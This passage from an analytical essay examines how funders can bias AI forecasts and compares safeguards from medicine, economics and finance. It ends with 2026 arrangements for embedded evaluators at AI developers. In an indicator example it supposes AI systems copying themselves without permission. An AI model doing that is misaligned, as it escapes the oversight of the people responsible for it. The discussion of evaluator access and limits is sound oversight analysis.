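which is 12% smaller than the original 24.9. The finding itself would widen the gap to about 31 points, because the sceptic starts so close to zero and barely moves.

FRI's real participants expected the gap to narrow even less. For the middle pair, the METR question would reduce it by 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. So the two camps will probably still disagree about almost everything that divided them in 2023, even after the question resolves in 2030.

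FRI also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds. It thinks this is most likely because people would see it as a sign of new evidence if someone they trust changed their mind. If so, a funder that supports many people in a field could also influence the beliefs of those it doesn't fund.

Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community had referred the concerned participants to FRI, so the funder helped to choose one side of a debate about its own views. This probably matters little for the finding that participants barely changed their views, but it matters a lot for the size of the gap between the two sides. FRI recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap does not show how divided experts are in general. FRI published its code and the participants' forecasts on the cruxes, according to its *adversarial-collab*.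 Outsiders can redo the calculations, but they cannot check how FRI chose the participants because they appear under aliases.

People rarely change their minds much in adversarial collaborations on other subjects either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. These findings are probably too favorable, because nobody who had started a collaboration without finishing it replied. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in FRI's tournament also left both sides with roughly the views they started with.

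### When the funder chooses the critics

A funder that picks its reviewers can largely decide what they will conclude. If Open Philanthropy had asked only Kokotajlo, Soares and Eli Lifland to review Carlsmith's report, the median estimate would have been 65%, compared with below 0.001% if it had asked only Thorstad, Ben Garfinkel and the anonymous computer scientist. In either case, all three reviewers would have been sincere and independent-minded, and the funder would not have needed to edit their reviews.

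Open Philanthropy published the reviews at both extremes, which is good evidence that it wasn't looking for a particular answer. But Carlsmith lists only the people who wrote reviews, not everyone the funder considered or asked. He mentions one other reviewer, an academic economist, who declined to make the review public in the same form.

Refusing to pay critics would not solve the problem. The median sceptic in FRI's collaboration worked on it for 80 hours, which few people would do for free, and those who would are often already committed to one side. Unpaid critics also have only published material to work with, whereas a funder can make access to private data a condition of its grant.

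If a paid reviewer finds a mistake in a formula, it doesn't matter who hired her, because anyone can confirm the mistake. But if reviewers report no serious problems, or if a paper quotes their average estimate, readers need to know how the funder chose them. A funder can avoid hearing about an error by not hiring people who would look for it.

It would help if someone other than the funder chose the reviewers. A foundation could let its best-known opponents nominate half of them, and publish the names of everyone it invited. Or it could pay an organisation like The Unjournal to choose them. That would make the reviewers more independent of the funder, but not fully, since reviewing organisations need money too. For example, The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* for a project comparing human and AI reviewers is an application to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

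### Review as a way to create doubt

Opponents of a forecast may have more money than its authors. An AI developer that wanted to delay a safety law could pay ten teams to reanalyse the forecast behind it and publicise every fault they found. Each fault might be real. Any forecast depends on debatable choices, and even a perfectly sound analysis will fail some tests by chance. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

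1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The ten teams together would almost certainly find something to publish.

Open data makes this easier, because hostile analysts can try many versions of an analysis and report only the most damaging one. For example, METR's alternative analyses gave Claude Opus 4.6 time horizons from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours. An opponent could quote the lowest figure and say METR had more than doubled the true value. But lowering every horizon by that proportion would delay a milestone by only about five months on an exponential trend that doubles every 4.3 months.

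Critics should have to show how much each objection changes the forecast, not only that its authors made a questionable choice. They should also disclose who paid them and list every test they ran. If they think the forecast is badly wrong, they can register their own, and both can eventually be compared with what happens.

Requiring authors to answer every objection gives a rich opponent another advantage. A critic can write in an hour an objection that takes the authors a week to answer, and a legislature may wait for the answer before it votes. An independent editor could reduce this problem by grouping similar objections and setting a deadline for each round. The authors would then have to answer only the objections that could change the result, and the rest would stay on the public record.

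## What the same safeguards achieved in medicine, economics and finance

No experiment has tested whether preregistration, open data or outside review reduces funder bias in AI forecasting. The nearest evidence comes from older fields with the same conflict of interest. Medicine has the most evidence, because drug companies pay for most trials of their own products and others often test the same drugs.

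### How much sponsored trials favour the sponsor

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues published by the medical research network Cochrane, combines papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would.

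Lundh's team could not attribute the difference to poor methods. The industry-funded studies did about as well as other studies on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

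Companies may simply pay for trials of better drugs, which could explain the difference without bias. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

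Most of this gap came from the trials that companies left unpublished. Suppose two equally good drugs are compared in 100 trials, and each wins 50 by luck. If the maker of one publishes all its wins and half its losses, readers see 50 wins and 25 losses, a success rate of 67%. Every published trial could still be flawless, so a reviewer who checked their methods would find nothing wrong.

Oostrom studied only antidepressants and antipsychotics. An outside researcher told Drug Discovery News that the results might not apply to other drugs and that the data did not fully capture the unpublished trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a broader project with 4,936 trials. It compares commercially funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis, a study that pools trials of similar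 treatments. A preliminary result from about a fifth of the data suggests a smaller bias than Oostrom found. If other trials showed a treatment cutting the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, commercially funded ones would show a cut of about 28%.

### What changed when researchers had to register

From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller after this rule took effect, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. This is the most direct evidence that preregistration reduces funder bias, because Oostrom measured the sponsor's advantage itself. But attitudes and other disclosure rules changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

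A better-known study, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), found a larger change. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

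Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the figures can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that routine care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, the year the US registry opened, so registration can't have fixed their main outcomes from the start, although it could have discouraged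 later changes.

In the paper's list of trials, successes fell even among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from about 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones. More than half of all the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing illness, and only four of the later ones did, but that change seems unlikely to explain the whole decline.

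The later success rate of 8% is low even for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The institute's choice of treatments to test may therefore explain part of its low rate.

Even if registration caused the whole fall, Kaplan and Irvin's study is only indirect evidence about funder bias. A public body paid for these trials, and the researchers had their own reasons to want a positive result. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but this support was unrelated to whether a trial reported a benefit. Many of the earlier papers did not report whether a company had contributed, which weakens that comparison.

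### Plans that nobody enforced

Registration restrains researchers only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They listed the outcomes each trial's researchers had promised to report, then looked for them in the paper. If the researchers openly declared a change, Goldacre's team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

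Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies between their planned and reported outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the papers broke. Goldacre's team wrote to them about all 58 trials, and they published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

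Goldacre's team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, so their results don't show how much bias the safeguards missed. One journal argued that a change is acceptable if it leaves a trial's main results unaffected, but readers can't judge that unless they know about the change. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why journals seldom do it.

Publishing trial plans does not seem to have made sponsored trials much less favourable to their sponsors since then. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 89% of those that had made their statistical plan available and in 88% of those that had not. This comparison is weak because the sample contains only highly cited trials, and trials of successful drugs are more likely to be cited often.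 The sponsored drugs may also have actually been better.

Economists have studied how detailed a plan needs to be. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers reporting randomised trials in leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, or trying different analyses or outcomes until one is statistically significant.

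Their main test uses results close to the usual threshold for significance, 1.96 standard errors. Without p-hacking, the number of results should not jump suddenly there. If researchers have pushed some results past the threshold, there will be too many just above it and too few just below.

Registered and unregistered trials had nearly the same share of results just above the threshold for statistical significance. Among registered trials, however, that share was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers had also filed a full analysis plan. Publication bias was also lower with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that significant results from registered trials were 2.1 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones if the trial had no plan, and 1.4 times as likely if it had one.

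Registration alone probably did little because researchers could register a trial without saying exactly how they would analyse it, and could do so after the trial had begun. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered at any time before it ended, and only 29 papers described trials registered before they began.

The main objection to the finding about plans is that researchers chose whether to write one. Careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan and less likely to p-hack anyway. A journal could settle this by requiring full plans from a random half of its authors.

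### What outsiders found in company data

The best-known case for open data in medicine is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for it. A 2001 paper, largely ghostwritten, reported that the drug was safe and effective. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from company documents and patient-level data and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective.

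The original plan had two main outcomes, one of which was the fall in patients' scores on a standard depression scale. The trial was meant to be big enough to detect a 4-point difference between drug and placebo, which the plan defined as the smallest difference that mattered to patients. Scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a 1.6-point difference that chance could easily explain. Le Noury and colleagues found no significant benefit on any of the other planned outcomes they analysed. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients who took the drug.

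The 2001 paper reported significant benefits on four outcomes, none of which was in the original plan. According to the company's own report on the trial, these outcomes came from a separate analysis plan it wrote about two months before learning which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this analysis plan but never received it. If the company had filed a dated copy in a public registry, anyone could have checked its claim.

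GSK did not accept that the 2001 paper was misleading and said it reflected the authors' "honestly-held views". Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that they might seem biased, since doubts about the paper had brought some of them together. They tried to limit their discretion by following the company's original plan, and they made the data available to others.

Open data also worked slowly here. The reanalysis came out 14 years after the original paper. The team had to negotiate for access to about 77,000 pages of patient records and could read them only through a remote system. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the team used the original records of 34% of the patients. Sasich (2015), in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, objected that the US drug regulator's website had already shown in 1998, three years before the misleading paper appeared, that paroxetine had not been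 proved safe and effective in children.

The medical device company Medtronic took part in a more ambitious test. Its product rhBMP-2 is a protein that encourages bone growth and helps vertebrae fuse after spinal surgery. In 2011 a US Senate committee began investigating whether Medtronic had improperly influenced research on the product. The inquiry found that the company had been heavily involved in drafting and editing papers by doctors it paid as consultants, according to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*.

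That August, Medtronic agreed to give its data to Yale University's Open Data Access (YODA) Project and pay for two independent reviews. Yale invited applications and chose teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. Both teams received patient-level data from the same 17 trials and worked without seeing each other's methods or results (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*). Neither team communicated directly with Medtronic, although a company representative commented on the drafts.

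The table shows some of their results as risk ratios, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with Medtronic's product than with the alternative, usually a bone graft.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion after 24 months | 1.14 (1.03–1.25) for all operations | 1.05 (0.88–1.24) for operations from the front; 1.16 (0.96–1.41) for operations from behind |
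| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

York concluded that the product made fusion more likely but reduced pain too little to matter to patients. Oregon found no proven advantage over a bone graft. They disagreed about fusion mainly because York combined all types of operation, while Oregon analyzed each type separately. Oregon's estimate for operations done through the back was slightly higher than York's overall estimate, but it came from fewer patients, so its interval included 1 (no difference).

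Both approaches were defensible, and a single team could have published either result without anyone suspecting bias. Having two teams showed readers how much the result depended on the approach. Neither result helped Medtronic much, so this case suggests that a company can pay for a credible review if somebody else chooses the reviewers. But it is only one case, and Medtronic was under unusual public pressure. Several of the researchers who compared the reviews also work at Yale, which ran the project.

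### Forecasts by bank analysts and finance ministries

Stock recommendations are closer to AI forecasts than drug trials are, because they are dated, published opinions that anyone can later compare with what happened. An analyst's employer may also earn fees from the company the analyst is writing about. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) examined "buy" recommendations on newly listed companies. Shares recommended by the bank that had brought the company to market did worse than shares recommended by other banks. Investors did not fully allow for this difference, although the banks' roles were public.

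Honest analysts could produce the same pattern, because companies may hire banks whose analysts already think well of them, much as a foundation may fund an institute whose views it shares.

Scoring may still have restrained the forecasts that were easiest to check. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols, in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998), found that analysts at a company's own bank gave more favourable recommendations and growth forecasts than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. A company soon reports its earnings, whereas a long-term growth forecast takes years to check. This fits the earlier calculation that forecasters gain more from shading a forecast when it is less likely to be scored. An AI forecaster could likewise be accurate about next year's benchmark scores and still shade a forecast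 for 2040.

Governments also publish forecasts that suit them, because forecasting strong growth makes it easier to promise lower deficits. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger, in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), found that governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic on average, even after years of public errors. Eurozone governments' forecasts were especially optimistic when their deficits exceeded the European Union's limit of 3% of GDP.

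Among the countries over the limit, the bias was smaller where an independent fiscal institution made its own forecasts. This is some evidence that independent forecasting helps, but governments choose whether to create these institutions, and those that do may already have been more careful with their budgets.

### Which findings carry over to AI forecasts

The size of the bias in drug trials is weak evidence about the size of any bias in AI forecasts. A drug company clearly gains if its drug looks good, but it is often unclear which AI forecast a foundation or government would prefer.

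Researchers could not easily measure the bias in AI forecasts as Oostrom did for drugs, either. The gap she found was 0.17 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size in a simple comparison of two groups, a researcher would need about

2 × 2.8² / 0.17² ≈ 543

independent forecasts in each group. There are nowhere near that many groups forecasting AI, and those that exist share data and read each other's work. A gap of half a standard deviation would still require about 63 in each group.

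Another difficulty is that nobody can rerun the years from 2026 to 2030 to find out whether a forecast was biased or unlucky, whereas doctors can test an antidepressant again with new patients and should find roughly the same effect.

Registration would probably catch less in AI forecasting than in medicine. A late-stage drug trial costs an average of $35 million, according to Oostrom, and needs doctors and patients, so it is hard to conceal completely. A forecaster can run a model a hundred times in an afternoon with different assumptions, publish one version and leave no trace of the other 99. Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest that registration without a full analysis plan would do little to prevent this. A full plan would do more, but only if someone checked the final report against it.

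Medicine also has institutions that can compel disclosure. Journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials, and regulators see trial results that companies would rather not publish. The James Lind Library, a history of fair tests in medicine, describes how researchers in 2008 used the US regulator's files to check what companies had published. AI forecasters, by contrast, can post reports on their own websites without going through a journal, and no regulator holds the versions they discarded.

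The lesson from Study 329 applies more directly. Le Noury and colleagues could show that the 2001 paper departed from the company's own plan because they had the plan. Critics of AI 2027 had the code but no earlier plan to compare it with, so they could identify programming mistakes but could only argue about the choice of growth curve. Open data would be more useful to a critic if the forecaster had also registered a detailed plan.

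The YODA Project's method would also work for AI forecasts. A funder could give the same data and question to two teams chosen by someone else and publish both answers. The funder would then see how much the forecast depended on each team's choices, without needing a regulator's help or waiting until 2030.

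## What none of the safeguards can check

An institute could follow the best examples from medicine by registering a full plan, opening its files and letting an outsider choose two rival teams to repeat the work. Readers still couldn't test its forecast for 2070 until that year, or check figures that AI developers keep secret. They also couldn't see which questions the funder chose not to ask, or which forecasters it chose not to support.

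### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Legislators who want to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe need an answer years before anyone can check it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. If humans did go extinct, no one could score the forecasts that had called extinction very unlikely.

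Many policy questions are also conditional, such as how likely a major AI accident would be if a government licensed large training runs. Nobody can score that forecast unless the government introduces licences, and even then nobody learns what would have happened without them. If a foundation forecasts that licences would be disastrous and this persuades legislators to drop the idea, the forecast will never be scored, so a forecaster who expects this can exaggerate without hurting their accuracy record.

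Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so an honest forecaster who believes that mandates save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

The same could happen with AI licences. In an invented example, licences cut the risk of an accident by a fifth, whether AI turns out to be hazardous or fairly safe.

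| | If AI is hazardous | If AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the government introduces licences | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with licences | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of an accident without licences | 50% | 5% |

The chance of an accident, given that the government introduces licences, is

(0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.04) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 27%

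The same calculation for the case without licences gives 9%, because the government mostly chooses not to require them when AI is fairly safe. A developer that opposes licences could publish both forecasts with all the working and let readers conclude that licences nearly triple the risk.

Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Legislators need that answer, but nobody can check it against events, because the same country can't be observed both with and without the policy.

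### Indicators and reciprocal scoring

Forecasters can partly get around the wait with indicator questions, which resolve within a few years and whose answers should say something about the distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will copy themselves without permission by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If they do copy themselves, her estimate should become

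(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 14%

and if they don't, it should fall to 7%. The indicator moves her only a few points, much as FRI's best cruxes hardly narrowed the gap between sceptics and concerned experts. Her 60% and 40% are also guesses that nobody can score, so a funder could choose forecasters whose guesses make the indicator look alarming.

Forecasters who rely on indicators also assume that progress on one kind of task carries over to others. METR found that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Anyone who uses software results to forecast the automation of office work has to guess how quickly that gap will close.

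How the indicator relates to the outcome is also uncertain. Moss's growth curves fitted the same past results, but their forecasts differed by years. A main author of METR's time-horizon paper points to a similar weakness in the AI Futures Project's model. A single parameter, which sets how quickly later doublings of the horizon get easier or harder, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its value.

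Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts without using the outcome. The organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could all settle on an answer that took little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if one of them always does the serious modelling, and the others know that somebody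 will, they can win only by all saying 500 million. This argument assumes that people who do the work expect other careful people to reach the same answer.

Forecasters may also ignore information they think the other group hasn't seen, such as an obscure article. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams would help less when an engineer has seen her employer's chip orders, since outsiders are unlikely to find them.

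Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win money for being close to the actual outcome, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, accuracy made no difference to the prize.

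On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored against outcomes and −0.52 for those scored against the panel (reciprocal scoring), a difference that chance could easily explain. People without an incentive to be accurate did worse, at −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, people scored against outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51).

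This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence that the method works for forecasts about 2100, because the participants were predicting things like next month's weather, on which superforecasters are accurate. On AI risk, nobody knows which panel to trust. If FRI had scored each camp in its adversarial collaboration against a second panel of like-minded people, both camps could have earned excellent scores, even though their estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

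The mathematical case for the method also assumes away funder bias. In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster receives an unbiased piece of information about the truth. She cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, so her best forecast is

*f* = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate agrees with the one she expects from the panel, and she states what she believes. Now suppose she believes the risk is 2% but expects 10% from a panel chosen by a worried foundation. If matching the panel matters three times as much to her as being right, she will say 8%. The prize would then strengthen the foundation's influence.

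Open Philanthropy and a US intelligence research agency helped pay for this research. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for existential risk, but they acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Figures that only the developer has

To extend a trend, forecasters need to know its current level, which AI developers often keep secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Outsiders know even less about how far AI has automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary company releases.

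In September 2026 Anthropic released one such figure, reporting that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). Claude "leads" at AL4, which means it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work.

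Outsiders can't repeat the ratings because they can't see the records. If Claude actually led 15% of the work, correctly rated all of it AL4 and wrongly gave the same rating to 13% of the rest, Anthropic would report 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic could largely settle whether the figure is right by having outsiders rate 200 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings. The margin of error would be about six percentage points, small enough to tell 15% from 26%.

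It is hard to say whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low figure. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like evidence that Claude can do a researcher's job. A high figure also supports its chief executive's argument that AI is advancing too fast. But it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its models are still below the early-warning threshold the company set for automated research.

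Reviewers with access to private material can challenge claims like these. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR later examined the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

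### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company promised to admit embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. At the end of the month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators had little bargaining power and faced possible conflicts of interest.

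Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

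METR is more independent financially. It says it accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. But a developer can withdraw that access, so an evaluator whose research depends on it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

In October METR began working inside Anthropic under the new arrangement, and in November OpenAI signed agreements for pilot projects with four organisations. The table shows the terms for two evaluators at each company, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

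| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but no model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | Its findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
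| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and test results, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

As thezvi argues, OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. They are brief, and the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. The pilots also cover alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards, so they would not help a forecaster estimate how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

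METR has studied that question at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August, before the September pledge, to 29 October, with access to data on compute, training and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

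Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 using Anthropic's own benchmark index, partly because its access let it include models that Anthropic had not released.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind these conclusions, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

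That is a reasonable argument for redaction, but the redactions remove the evidence that forecasters most need. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that they covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as whether research will run short of compute or data. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident of this.

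A milestone that would have taken four more years at the old pace would take two years at twice that pace, but METR's range allows anything from 16 to 37 months. An outsider who suspects that METR favoured either end cannot recalculate the range.

A second evaluator, chosen by someone else, could examine the same private evidence and publish a separate estimate, as the two teams did with Medtronic's data. Anthropic could also give the full report to a third party to release in perhaps two years, when it would be less useful to competitors. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators until then, but the evaluators would know that others would eventually check their work.

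### How to double convictions without hiding anything

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow use an imaginary trial to show how much a person can gain by choosing what to investigate. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

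The prosecutor can do better than that with a weaker investigation. He chooses one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of innocent ones. He has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Out of 100 defendants, the evidence points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 70 × 3/7 = 30 of the innocent ones. Each of these 60 therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

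The judge has reasoned correctly, but the investigation has not made her right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is still right in 70 cases.

A foundation that wants a new AI law could do much the same. Suppose legislators see a 30% chance that the next AI models will be able to carry out a major cyberattack alone, and will adopt the law if their estimate reaches 50%. The foundation pays for a test that a model with this ability would always pass, but that a weaker model would pass three times out of seven. It registers the test, publishes the code and invites critics to rerun everything. They find no errors, yet the test has raised the chance that the law is adopted from zero to 60%. A developer that opposes the law would do best not to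 pay for any test.

Real funders rarely know so precisely what would persuade a legislature, and they can't order a test with exactly the right error rate, so their advantage is probably smaller than the prosecutor's. It also depends on nobody else investigating. A defendant whose probability of guilt is exactly 50% needs only a little more evidence in his favour to go free, so a defence lawyer who could order one more test would remove much of the prosecutor's advantage.

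The best remedy is therefore to let people with opposing interests ask questions too. An institute could invite a funder's critics to write half of the questions in a survey and publish any it rejects. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking forecasters to judge how informative each question is and scoring them on how well they predict one another's judgements. This could expose uninformative questions, but a panel with the same blind spot as the funder would miss the same important questions.

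### Twenty honest forecasters

A funder can also shift a whole field by choosing whom to support. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it. This can happen if researchers use different methods and the field rewards merit, both of which people usually consider healthy.

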